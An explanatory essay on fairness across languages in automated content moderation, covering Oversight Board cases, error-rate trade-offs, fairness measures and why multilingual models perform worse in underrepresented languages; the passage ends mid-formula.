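# Fairness across languages in AI content moderation, and the limits of pretrained multilingual models

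## What does automated moderation do, and which languages are underrepresented?

Content moderation means deciding whether a user's post breaks a platform's rules and what to do about it. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes many of these decisions alone and sorts the rest for human reviewers. For written posts, the software is usually a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Most of that text is in English and a few other languages, while the world has more than 7,000. Platforms have tried to cover more languages with multilingual models, which learn from text in many languages at once. These models sometimes remove posts that broke no rule or leave abuse up, and they make these mistakes more often in some languages than in others.

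### The path of one post

In December 2023, a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two frightened, bleeding men. Bystanders question them in Igbo, one of the country's major languages, and one of the men gives his name and explains, apparently under coercion, that people beat him for having sex with another man. The English caption mocks them. Nigeria criminalises same-sex relationships, so showing the men's faces put them in danger. The video stayed up for about five months and got more than 3.6 million views. A user took the case to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* explains what went wrong.

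A platform first has to identify a post's language, since that determines which reviewers get it. In one case, Meta's system labelled a post containing an Igbo video as English because of its caption, and sent it to English-speaking reviewers. Meta does not support Igbo for review at scale. If the system had recognised the language, the video would have gone to "language-agnostic" reviewers, who work from machine translations. When the Oversight Board asked, Meta's staff first mistook the Igbo for Swahili. Detection can fail on English too. In the Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), an Instagram comment from a thread about racism in Ireland used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta's classifier did not identify the comment as English with enough confidence, so it took no action.

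A classifier is a model that sorts posts into categories. It gives each post a score for a given rule, say 0.93 for hate speech, which is meant to reflect how likely a violation is. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that uses this prediction to determine whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers. The platform acts when a score exceeds a threshold, and it can set more than one. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's systems may remove a post that is nearly certain to break the rules and queue less certain cases for human review.

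Meta ranks posts in the review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to violate a rule. If that likelihood comes from the model's score, as it presumably does, then a model that underrates abuse in some language both fails to remove an abusive post and pushes it down the queue. User reports are also part of the process, and they matter more than they used to. Meta told the Oversight Board that since January 2025 it has removed hateful conduct based on reports from users and trusted partners, and no longer on automated detection alone, with exceptions for countries in crisis.

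Ninety-two users filed 112 reports about the Nigerian video. Two reviewers found no violation, and a third agreed with them after a user appealed. Language was only part of the problem, because all three seem to have checked the video against a single rule on bullying and ignored the four rules it did break. Meta removed the video in May 2024, after the Board took up the case.

Appeals also depend on having people who read the language. In another Oversight Board case, Meta had removed a post even though its rules allow reporting on terrorist organisations. The user's appeal failed, and the post went into a queue that Meta keeps for catching wrongful removals, but nobody reviewed it there. Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers to that queue, and the post did not rank as a priority.

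### Three kinds of model

Until about 2018, social media companies generally trained a separate classifier for every language and every type of harm, according to Nicholas and Bhatia in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*. Each classifier needed its own labelled data, meaning posts that people had marked as harmful or harmless. Today's models start from a pretrained model, which has learned from general text before anyone trains it for moderation.

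The oldest kind is a classifier built on a multilingual encoder, a model that turns text into numbers that represent its content. The best-known example is XLM-R, which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) built at Facebook and described in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They collected more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, hid some of the words, and trained the model to fill the gaps, which requires no labels. A platform then fine-tunes the encoder by training it further on labelled posts until it gives a usable score for, say, hate speech.

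All 100 languages share one model and one vocabulary, so part of what the model learns from labelled English posts carries over to the other languages. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R averaged 80.9% accuracy across 15 languages after training on the task only in English. That task is very different from judging whether a joke is a slur. Encoders are also small and fast, which is why developers still build on them. *Opir* (2026), for example, describes the multilingual versions of its Opir safety classifiers as encoders trained on machine translations in 23 languages.

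A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *Bielik Guard* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with starting this approach, in which a model that follows written instructions checks text against a list of harm categories. Developers build guards mainly to screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer, but guards can also label social media posts. Language coverage has grown quickly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites PolyGuard, which reportedly covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which reportedly covers 119. It also notes that much of the multilingual training data for such guards is machine-translated English safety data. Other developers target fewer languages. Bielik Guard is for Polish only, and *IndicGuard* (2026) fine-tunes a general four-billion-parameter model for ten South Asian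 languages and English.

The third option is to use a general language model without training it for moderation. The platform puts its written policy and the post into a prompt and asks the model whether the post breaks the rules. This is called zero-shot use because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains that a platform can then change a rule by editing the policy text, instead of labelling new data and retraining. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) finds the method convenient but too unstable to rely on alone, partly because users can evade it with tricks such as prompt injection, where a post contains hidden instructions to the model.

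Platforms combine these kinds of system. Meta has told the Oversight Board that large language models now give a second opinion on its older classifiers' decisions, mostly on posts already flagged for removal. Checking flagged posts can prevent the removal of harmless ones, but it doesn't catch abuse that the classifiers missed. Meta has since begun experimenting with a larger role for newer AI systems. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, these systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

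### Wrongful removal and missed harm

The Nigerian video is a case of missed harm, but moderation can also remove posts wrongly. In April 2021, two months after the army seized power in Myanmar, a Facebook user there who opposed the coup posted ways to cut off the army's money and, in passing, swore at "ta-yote" over Hong Kong. In Burmese that word can mean either China or the Chinese. Facebook read it as an attack on Chinese people and deleted the post as hate speech. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Myanmar bot*. Both of its translators took the word to mean the Chinese state, and none of the roughly half a million people who saw the post had reported it.

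Four Burmese-language reviewers had agreed on the removal, so this was a human error, but an automated system could easily have learned to repeat it. The first reviewer saw a shared copy of the post only because Facebook had sampled it to train a classifier on labels like the one this reviewer gave.

Each type of error has its own rate. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 posts in some language are harmful, and that a model flags 80 of those along with 198 harmless posts. Its miss rate, the share of harmful posts that it fails to flag, is 20%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of harmful posts that the model does flag, which here is 80%. The model's false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags, is 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, is only 29% (80 out of 278), because harmless posts are so much more common than harmful ones.

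Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 20 missed posts but also flag more harmless ones, and raising it would do the reverse. Sabadin and colleagues point out that if a platform makes its system less sensitive because it keeps flagging a language community's ordinary speech, that community also loses protection from abuse. They argue that the two errors tend to fall on the same communities, though they concede that most of the evidence for each comes from different populations. Whether a fair system should equalise one error rate, the other or both is a separate question.

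### What makes a language underrepresented

A language is underrepresented if it has little text or labelled data for training models, however many people speak it. The usual reference, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts 2,485 languages into six classes. It counts each language's Wikipedia pages, as a measure of unlabelled text, and its labelled datasets in two large research catalogues.

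| Class and name | Data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually no text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3, Rising Stars | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
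| 4, Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Vietnamese, Dutch |
| 5, Winners | Much of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Languages in classes 0 to 3 are short of at least one kind of data, and together they have about 3.4 billion speakers. The boundaries between classes are imprecise. Vietnamese is in class 4, but Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) call it a medium-resource language in *Lost in Translation* and place it among the lower-resource languages in an article on moderation from the same year. They consider the quality and variety of the text as well as its volume, which seems right, since much of the online text in smaller languages is bad machine translation or comes from narrow sources such as religious books. For moderation, the classes probably overstate how well resourced a language is, because any labelled dataset moves a language up,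 even one that has nothing to do with abuse.

A language with many speakers can still have little text or labelled data. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages, identified in their slides, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity in the NLP world* (2020), as Dutch and Somali. Dutch has 29 million speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles and 69 labelled resources, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two labelled resources. The training text of XLM-R is also uneven. Conneau and colleagues list 505 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Icelandic and only 24 million for Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers.

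A more recent count shows the same pattern. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had ten models. Igbo, the language of the Nigerian video, has about 31 million speakers but had no more models than Breton, which has about 200,000. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (both on a logarithmic scale). These counts show that people have made an effort to build models for a language, but they don't measure how good the models are.

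Counting by language also hides gaps within a language. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, but XLM-R's training text has only 88 million tokens of Hindi written that way, compared with 1,715 million in the usual script. The same person may therefore be well or badly supported depending on which script they use. Sabadin and colleagues point out that resources for individual languages don't adequately cover messages that mix two languages. Dialects can also be poorly supported. Arabic as a whole has a good deal of data, but this is little use to speakers whose dialect has little. Nicholas and Bhatia report complaints from Palestinian activists that platforms removed their posts over a word that people in another Arabic-speaking community associated with a terror group.

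### The question of adaptation

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) documents that chatbots' own safety behaviour is also weaker in some languages, but what a chatbot will write is a separate problem from how a platform treats its users' posts. For users' posts, the central practical question is whether a platform can use a model trained on many languages as it is to moderate posts in a given language, or whether the model first needs adaptation, meaning further training or adjustment for that language and task.

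There is a serious case for using a pretrained multilingual model as it is. Nobody is about to label thousands of abusive posts in each of the 2,191 languages of class 0, and human review has not filled the gap. Meta had a few Igbo speakers for difficult cases but none reviewing at scale, so a model trained on even a little Igbo may be a real improvement. However, what a model learns from one language may not transfer to another. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of "uso", the Basque word for dove. A model trained mostly on English may connect it with peace, but in Basque it can be an insult. A developer can truthfully list Basque among the languages such a model covers even if the model misses the insult.

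## What would equal treatment of languages mean?

A platform that wants to treat languages equally first has to decide what should be equal. It could try to equalize the share of harmless posts it flags, the share of harmful posts it misses, or the chance that a flagged post is actually harmful. When harmful posts are more common in one language than in another, no realistic system can equalize all three.

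### The measures

The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that are flagged, matters most to people who write in the language, since their harmless posts may be flagged. The miss rate, the share of harmful posts that are not flagged, matters most to the people the abuse targets. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, matters to reviewers, who have to read what the system flags. It also shows how far a platform can trust a flag without a reviewer.

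*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines a standard called equalised odds, which a system meets if its false positive rate and its miss rate are both the same in every group. The paper rejects the simpler rule of giving every group the same share of positive decisions, because even a perfect system would break that rule when the true rates differ between groups. It also offers a weaker standard that equalises only one of the two error rates. In lending, the paper's main example, choosing which rate to equalise is fairly easy, because people who would repay should have an equal chance of a loan. The choice is harder in moderation, because an equal false positive rate protects a language's speakers and an equal miss rate protects the targets of abuse.

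Calibration within groups concerns the scores rather than the decisions. In each language, for example, 90% of the posts that score 0.9 should be harmful. F1 parity is a cruder measure. It compares languages on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) divide a language's F1 by the F1 for English, so that 1 means parity. They warn that the ratio is useful only when the models, tasks and test data are similar.

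All of these measures assume the labels are correct. Four Burmese-language reviewers agreed to remove the Myanmar post about "ta-yote", so a test that relied on their labels would have counted the removal as a success.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two hypothetical languages, A and B, have 100,000 posts each, and 1% of posts in A and 0.3% in B are hateful. In the first case, the model works equally well in both languages, catching 80% of hateful posts and flagging 1% of harmless ones. In the second, it works worse in B, catching 50% of hateful posts and flagging 3% of harmless ones.

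| Case | Hateful posts | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% | 0.57 |
| B, same error rates as A | 300 | 240 | 997 | 19% | 0.31 |
| B, higher error rates | 300 | 150 | 2,991 | 5% | 0.09 |

With identical error rates, a flag in A is right almost half the time and a flag in B less than a fifth of the time. The model is no worse in B, which has less hate among about the same number of harmless posts. F1 parity is also misleading here, because the ratio of 0.54 looks like poor service although equalised odds holds exactly. With the higher error rates, about 95% of the posts flagged in B are harmless, and the platform would wrongly take them down if it removed flagged posts without review.

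Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties these quantities together. If p is the share of posts that are harmful, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

When p differs between two languages, at least one of the other three quantities has to differ too, unless the system never flags a harmless post or never catches a harmful one. For B to match A's precision of 45% while still catching 80% of hate, the model would have to flag only 0.3% of harmless posts in B, against 1% in A. If the model can't separate hateful from harmless posts that well, the platform has to raise B's threshold and miss more hate. If the scores of hateful and harmless posts each follow a bell curve of the same width, B's miss rate would rise from 20% to about 37%. In this case, the fair-sounding rule of acting only when equally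 sure in every language gives people in B much less protection.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company that made the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

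Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of harmful cases is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of harmless cases. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or harm is equally common in both groups.

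The example shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score of all posts in a language equals the share that are hateful. Suppose hateful posts average 0.8 in both languages. For the overall average to match the share of hateful posts, which is 1% in A, harmless posts must average about 0.002 in A and about 0.0006 in B. Harmless posts in A score more than three times as high, though the people who wrote them did nothing different. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of harm.

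The rarity of hate in B explains only part of the drop in precision. In the table, it accounts for the fall from 45% to 19%, but the fall from 19% to 5% comes from the model's extra mistakes. Error rates separate these two causes, so they are the better basis for comparing languages. Precision is still worth reporting, because a platform can use it to decide whether to act on flags without a reviewer.

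### One threshold for every language

The simplest way to run a multilingual model is to use one threshold for every language, but this works only if a given score means the same thing in each. With the bell curves from before, a model might separate hateful from harmless posts equally well in three languages, but give scores that are half a standard deviation too high in one and half a standard deviation too low in another. At the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate in the unshifted language, the language with high scores has a 3.4% false positive rate and a 9% miss rate, so it loses more than three times as many harmless posts. The language with low scores has a 0.2% false positive rate and a 37% miss rate, so nearly twice as much of the abuse stays up.

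Google's Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of text and closes at the end of 2026, showed something like the upward shift. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, which Perspective's documentation recommended, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English. The researchers got similar results when they translated Italian tweets into both languages, which suggests that the gap did not arise only because machine translation softened insults in the English versions. The problem can therefore affect even languages with plenty of training data, such as German.

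Perspective's scores were also hard to interpret in any language. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective's developers normalised them against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike a real platform. Suppose that 90% of the posts scoring 0.9 in such a balanced set are toxic. If posts on the platform differ from that set only in the share that are toxic, about 8% of posts with the same score would be toxic in language A and 3% in language B.

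Models can also give correct answers lower confidence scores in some languages than in English. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on sorting 1,000 voice assistant requests by purpose, in 51 languages, and accepted an answer only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's model reached that threshold for 59% of the requests in English and 27% in Javanese. Much of this gap was not due to wrong answers. Among requests that a model got right both in English and in another language, the English version reached the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average depending on the model. The study did not test moderation, but a platform that removes posts only above 0.9 could have the same problem. Its model could recognise abuse in a Javanese post but score it too low for removal, so the post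 would stay up or wait for a reviewer the platform may not have.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. The analysis by Hardt and colleagues implies that this fixes the problem completely if scores in some languages are only shifted up or down, because the same combinations of false positives and misses are then available in every language. In practice, the model usually also separates cases less well in some languages. In an exploratory test of OpenAI's model, Yao and colleagues found that the threshold needed to keep errors among accepted answers within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. In the main study, they gave each language its own threshold for that target, but the models still accepted a share of English requests 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the average for the other languages.

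Setting separate thresholds also requires test data in each language. Harmless text is enough to control false positives, and it is much easier to get than labelled abuse. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, used professionally written harmless sentences to adjust a toxicity classifier for differences between languages and to set thresholds at a false positive rate of about 5%. But a threshold chosen this way could still miss most of the abuse in a language, and testing on harmless sentences would not reveal this.

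Moving the threshold doesn't help where the model can't distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones. AUC measures this ability as the chance that a random harmful post scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. If both kinds of post have the same distribution of scores, any threshold flags the same share of each, and catching 80% of the harmful posts means flagging 80% of the harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues found that an open toxicity classifier had an AUC not far from 0.5 on deliberately hard test cases in eleven languages. Typical scores for harmless cases were 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, and at a single threshold the classifier missed more hate in French and wrongly flagged more posts in Portuguese. A different threshold would mostly replace one kind of error with the other. The only remedy is a model that distinguishes the posts better, or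 human reviewers who can.

### The gap between the best and worst language

The gap between the highest and lowest error rates across languages is a natural headline figure for fairness, but it is badly misleading in small tests. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten varieties, and researchers test it on 100 cases in each. Sabadin and colleagues found by simulation that the expected measured gap is 9.2 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

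This follows from sampling error. With 100 cases and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are about three standard deviations apart on average. Comparing more languages widens the gap because there are more chances of an extreme result. With 20 varieties and 50 cases each, the gap reaches 15.5 points. Adding cases shrinks it slowly, so ten varieties with 400 cases each still have a gap of 4.6 points.

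Other summary measures have the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022), written at Twitter, shows that common measures of disparity between groups are biased upwards, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the expected measured value equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. In one dataset, the usual measures indicated significant disparities that disappeared after correction. Leaving out the small groups would also reduce the bias, but it would exclude the people the test is often meant to protect.

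The usual way to express uncertainty, a bootstrap interval, doesn't solve this. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the test results and records how much the gap varies. But the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and the interval tends to sit above zero even when there is no real gap. The interval should include the true gap 95% of the time. In the simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, it never did when the true gap was zero, and it did only 64% to 76% of the time when the true gap was 10 points.

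They recommend a permutation test instead. The researcher pools the results from all varieties, randomly reassigns them so that each variety keeps its original number of cases, and calculates the gap again. Repeating this thousands of times shows what gap to expect if every variety had equal service, and how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Many tests generate several cases from one sentence template, and those cases tend to succeed or fail together, so the researcher should shuffle each template's cases as a unit.

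The test also has to be large enough to detect differences in error rates. At a base error rate of 10%, Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting one variety with an error rate 10 points higher. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 800. Each language needs that many harmful cases and that many harmless ones, so a test of 20 languages needs about 8,000 labelled cases for the larger difference and 32,000 for the smaller. Collecting them from ordinary posts would be slow, because in language B, where 0.3% of posts are hateful, someone would have to read about 67,000 random posts to find 200 hateful ones.

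Two of the three authors founded Tuteliq, a company that sells, or hopes to sell, systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it, so they have an interest in how people judge such systems. The statistics don't depend on that interest, because anyone can reproduce the 9.2 points with a short simulation, and Lum and colleagues had already established the general problem.

### Which languages should come first?

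Even with perfect measurements, a platform has to decide what to aim for. Equal error rates are the most obvious aim, but Hardt and colleagues show that a system that meets this standard, known as equalised odds, can perform no better in any group than it does in the worst-served one. They see this as a strength, because a company that wants good results for its main market then has to build a good model for everyone.

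But a company could also reach parity by making moderation worse in the best-served language. If the model in B stays at a 50% miss rate and a 3% false positive rate, bringing A down to the same level would leave up 300 more hateful posts in A and flag 1,980 more harmless ones. Nobody who writes in B would benefit. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that many standard fairness methods do it. They object to losses that help nobody. Moving reviewers from English to Igbo might make English moderation slightly worse, but their objection would not apply because Igbo speakers would benefit.

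I think their objection succeeds against parity as the only goal. The incentive Hardt and colleagues describe works only if someone enforces the rule and the company would rather improve B than degrade A.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum standards, under which every group gets at least a certain level of performance and no group has to get worse. For moderation, a platform might have to catch at least 70% of hateful posts in each language and flag at most 2% of harmless ones. The standard has to cover both rates, because a platform could meet a standard for missed hate alone by lowering the threshold in B and removing more harmless posts.

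Human rights law gives some support to such a minimum. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, points out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from discriminating on the basis of language, and that the UN human rights office has warned that poor performance in some languages can be a form of discrimination. However, the covenant binds states, while companies have a weaker responsibility to respect these rights under UN principles.

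A minimum standard doesn't settle which language to spend money on first. Helping the worst-served language first is appealing, but that language may have very few users and be very expensive to improve. According to Mukherjee and Mathew, most platforms instead invest where they have the most users. The best argument for this is that it counts every person equally. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) formalizes the choice by weighting each language's performance either by its number of speakers or equally. When weighted by speakers, an improvement in Igbo counts about 150 times as much as the same improvement in Breton.

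*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) combines the speaker-weighted score with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is zero when performance is equal in all languages, even if it is equally bad, so it should be read alongside the speaker-weighted score. Another drawback of counting current users, as platforms do, is that people may avoid a platform because it serves their language badly, and their absence then becomes a reason not to improve it.

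Mukherjee and Mathew would set priorities by risk. In their formula, risk depends on a community's vulnerability (including conflict, instability and the number of young users), how much it relies on the platform, and how badly the current system serves it. They leave open how to weigh these factors, so two platforms could use the formula and rank the same languages quite differently. Still, risk seems the best guide to what should come first, because a missed threat can lead to a death and most wrongful removals do not. Meta already makes a risk-based exception by keeping automated removal of hateful conduct for countries in crisis.

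Such a policy has to start before the crisis, because finding reviewers and labelling posts takes time. It also has to cover risks other than war or mass violence. The two men in the Nigerian video were in danger from a crowd and a criminal law, in a language that Meta did not support for review at scale.

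## Why do multilingual models learn some languages less well?

A model can make more mistakes in a language because the web has little clean text in that language, because the model splits the language's words into fragments, or because the model is too small for all the languages its developers trained it on. A model can also read a language fairly well and still misjudge abuse in it, if everything the model learned about abuse came from English. More text or a larger model helps with reading but may not correct what the model has learned about abuse.

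### Too little text, and much of it bad

Developers collect most of their training text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They use a program to guess each page's language. For the encoder XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues used one snapshot of the archive for English and twelve for every other language. They still collected 300.8 gigabytes of English and only 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. In their experience, a model of this type usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text. Hausa is close to that minimum, and Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, is below it with 0.1 gigabytes.

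Much of the text labeled as being in smaller languages is in another language or isn't language at all. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers check samples from 205 collections, each one language's part of a public dataset. In 87 collections, fewer than half of the sampled sentences were usable, and in 15 none were. Three of the five datasets consist of translated sentence pairs, where a wrong translation also counted as a failure. The other two contain the kind of text that language models train on, and in 20 of their 99 collections, fewer than half of the sampled sentences were usable. The volunteers focused on the smallest collections, so these shares don't hold for languages in general.

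Much of the text labelled Shona in one dataset was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Some of the worst text was in Latin letters for languages that normally use another script. In one dataset, all of the sampled Urdu in its usual script was acceptable, but only 0.5% of the romanised Urdu was. This is a problem for moderation because many people type this way on social media.

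Developers could easily overlook poor data in smaller languages, because large languages dominate averages weighted by size. In mC4, a dataset for language models, 93% of sentences were good when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% were when all languages counted equally. Filtering out bad data can also remove good text. One filter raised the share of real Lingala in a collection from 8% to 80%, but discarded half of the genuine Lingala sentences. mC4 also excludes every page containing a word from a list of "bad words". That presumably removed a lot of pornography, but a model trained on mC4 has also seen less of the language that moderators deal with.

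These datasets date from 2020 or earlier, and later ones have been cleaned more carefully, but cleaning doesn't produce more text. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used MADLAD-400, a curated collection in more than 400 languages, but Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each still had less than 0.3% as much text as English.

### Showing the model the same text again

If developers sampled training text in proportion to how much they had in each language, XLM-R would have been trained on about 1,000 English passages for every one in Hausa. To reduce this imbalance, they make each language's share of the training proportional to *n* raised to an exponent below 1, where *n* is its number of sentences. Conneau and colleagues used an exponent of 0.3. Since 1,000 to the power of 0.3 is about 8, the model was trained on about 8 English passages for every one in Hausa.

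But there was no more Hausa text, so training repeated the same text, and each Hausa sentence came up about 125 times as often as each English one. An exponent of 0.3 gave the best results overall. Higher values improved results in English and French but worsened them in Swahili and Urdu.

Repetition helps less each time. Longpre and colleagues estimate how much fresh text a repeated text is worth. If a language has *U* tokens of distinct text and the model trains on *D* tokens of it, the effective amount is simply *D* until the text runs out. After that it is

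U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ measures how quickly repetition stops helping. However large *D* becomes, the result never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.1, a made-up value, endless repetition of the Hausa text would be worth eleven times as much text, which hardly dents a gap of 1,000 times. In their experiments, the returns from further training visibly shrank for Hindi and Swahili.

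The subject of the repeated text matters too, because a model can train on a Bible translation a hundred times without learning how people insult each other online. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) gathered text in 1,572 languages from 24 sources and found the 1.5 million tokens they needed in only 252. Over a thousand more languages reached 100,000 tokens, largely because of Bible translations.

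### How words become tokens

Before a model processes a post, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by merging sequences that often occur together in sample text, so common words in well-represented languages get their own tokens. Many tokenisers split all other text into smaller pieces, if necessary into single bytes, the units in which computers store text.

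Such a tokeniser typically cuts "I love you" into three tokens, one per word. In Amharic the same sentence, said to a man, is እወድሃለሁ, a single word of six characters. Each character takes three bytes, so a tokeniser that had learned no Amharic sequences would cut the sentence into 18 tokens, none of which means anything by itself.

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) report that the tokeniser then used by ChatGPT and GPT-4 split a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, into nine tokens, while the English word took one. To measure the gap across languages, they took 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that human translators had put into 200 languages and divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English.

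| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | XLM-R | ByT5, which reads bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Italian | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Bulgarian | 2.64 | 1.16 | 1.89 |
| Standard Arabic | 3.04 | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| Shan | 15.05 | 4.43 | 3.94 |

XLM-R has a much smaller gap between languages in token counts than GPT-4 did because its developers built the vocabulary for many languages, but it still needs more than four times as many tokens for Shan as for English. Models that read bytes instead of using a vocabulary still have a gap, since the standard text encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for each Shan consonant or diacritic.

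Text that takes more tokens is slower to process and costs more for a platform that pays by the token. It also uses more of a model's limited input length. If a classifier built on XLM-R reads at most 512 tokens, a Shan post reaches that limit with content that English would express in about 115 tokens. The classifier misses anything abusive after that point unless the platform splits the post.

It is harder to tell how much splitting words into more tokens hurts accuracy. Conneau and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens while keeping the model's total size constant, and average accuracy on a language-understanding test rose by 2.8%. Vocabulary size therefore affects accuracy, but token counts are a poor substitute for error rates. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for comparing tokenisers, warns that its fairness measures capture costs,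 not differences in what models can do in each language.

Uneven tokenisation may be the easiest cause to fix, at least for a developer building a new model. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needed 12.5 times as many tokens as English in GPT-4's tokeniser. Petrov and colleagues measured only 1.2 times as many in the tokeniser of MuRIL, a model for Indian languages and English.

### Competition for space in the model

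Languages in one model also compete for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality. They trained models of equal size on Wikipedia text in different numbers of languages and tested how well they identified whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, because the model could use what it had learned from the others. Adding more languages then lowered accuracy in all of them, and the average fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Larger models recovered some of the lost accuracy. A wider model with 30 languages matched the one with 7, but an even wider one with 100 languages was still less accurate.

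Sharing a model mainly hurts languages that have a lot of training text. Chang and colleagues trained over 10,000 small models, most of which combined one target language with ten others. When the target language had only a million tokens, adding text in similar languages helped as much as having 33% more text in the target language. When it had a billion tokens, adding a billion tokens in other languages did as much damage as deleting 63% of the target text, or 88% in the smallest models. For a language with little text, such as Shan, a shared model is probably better than a separate one. The benefit is modest, since a third of a million tokens is about the length of a few novels.

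Their largest model had 45 million parameters, less than a tenth of XLM-R's 550 million, so these figures say little about current systems. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They describe a model's loss in a language, meaning how badly it predicts text in that language, as

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

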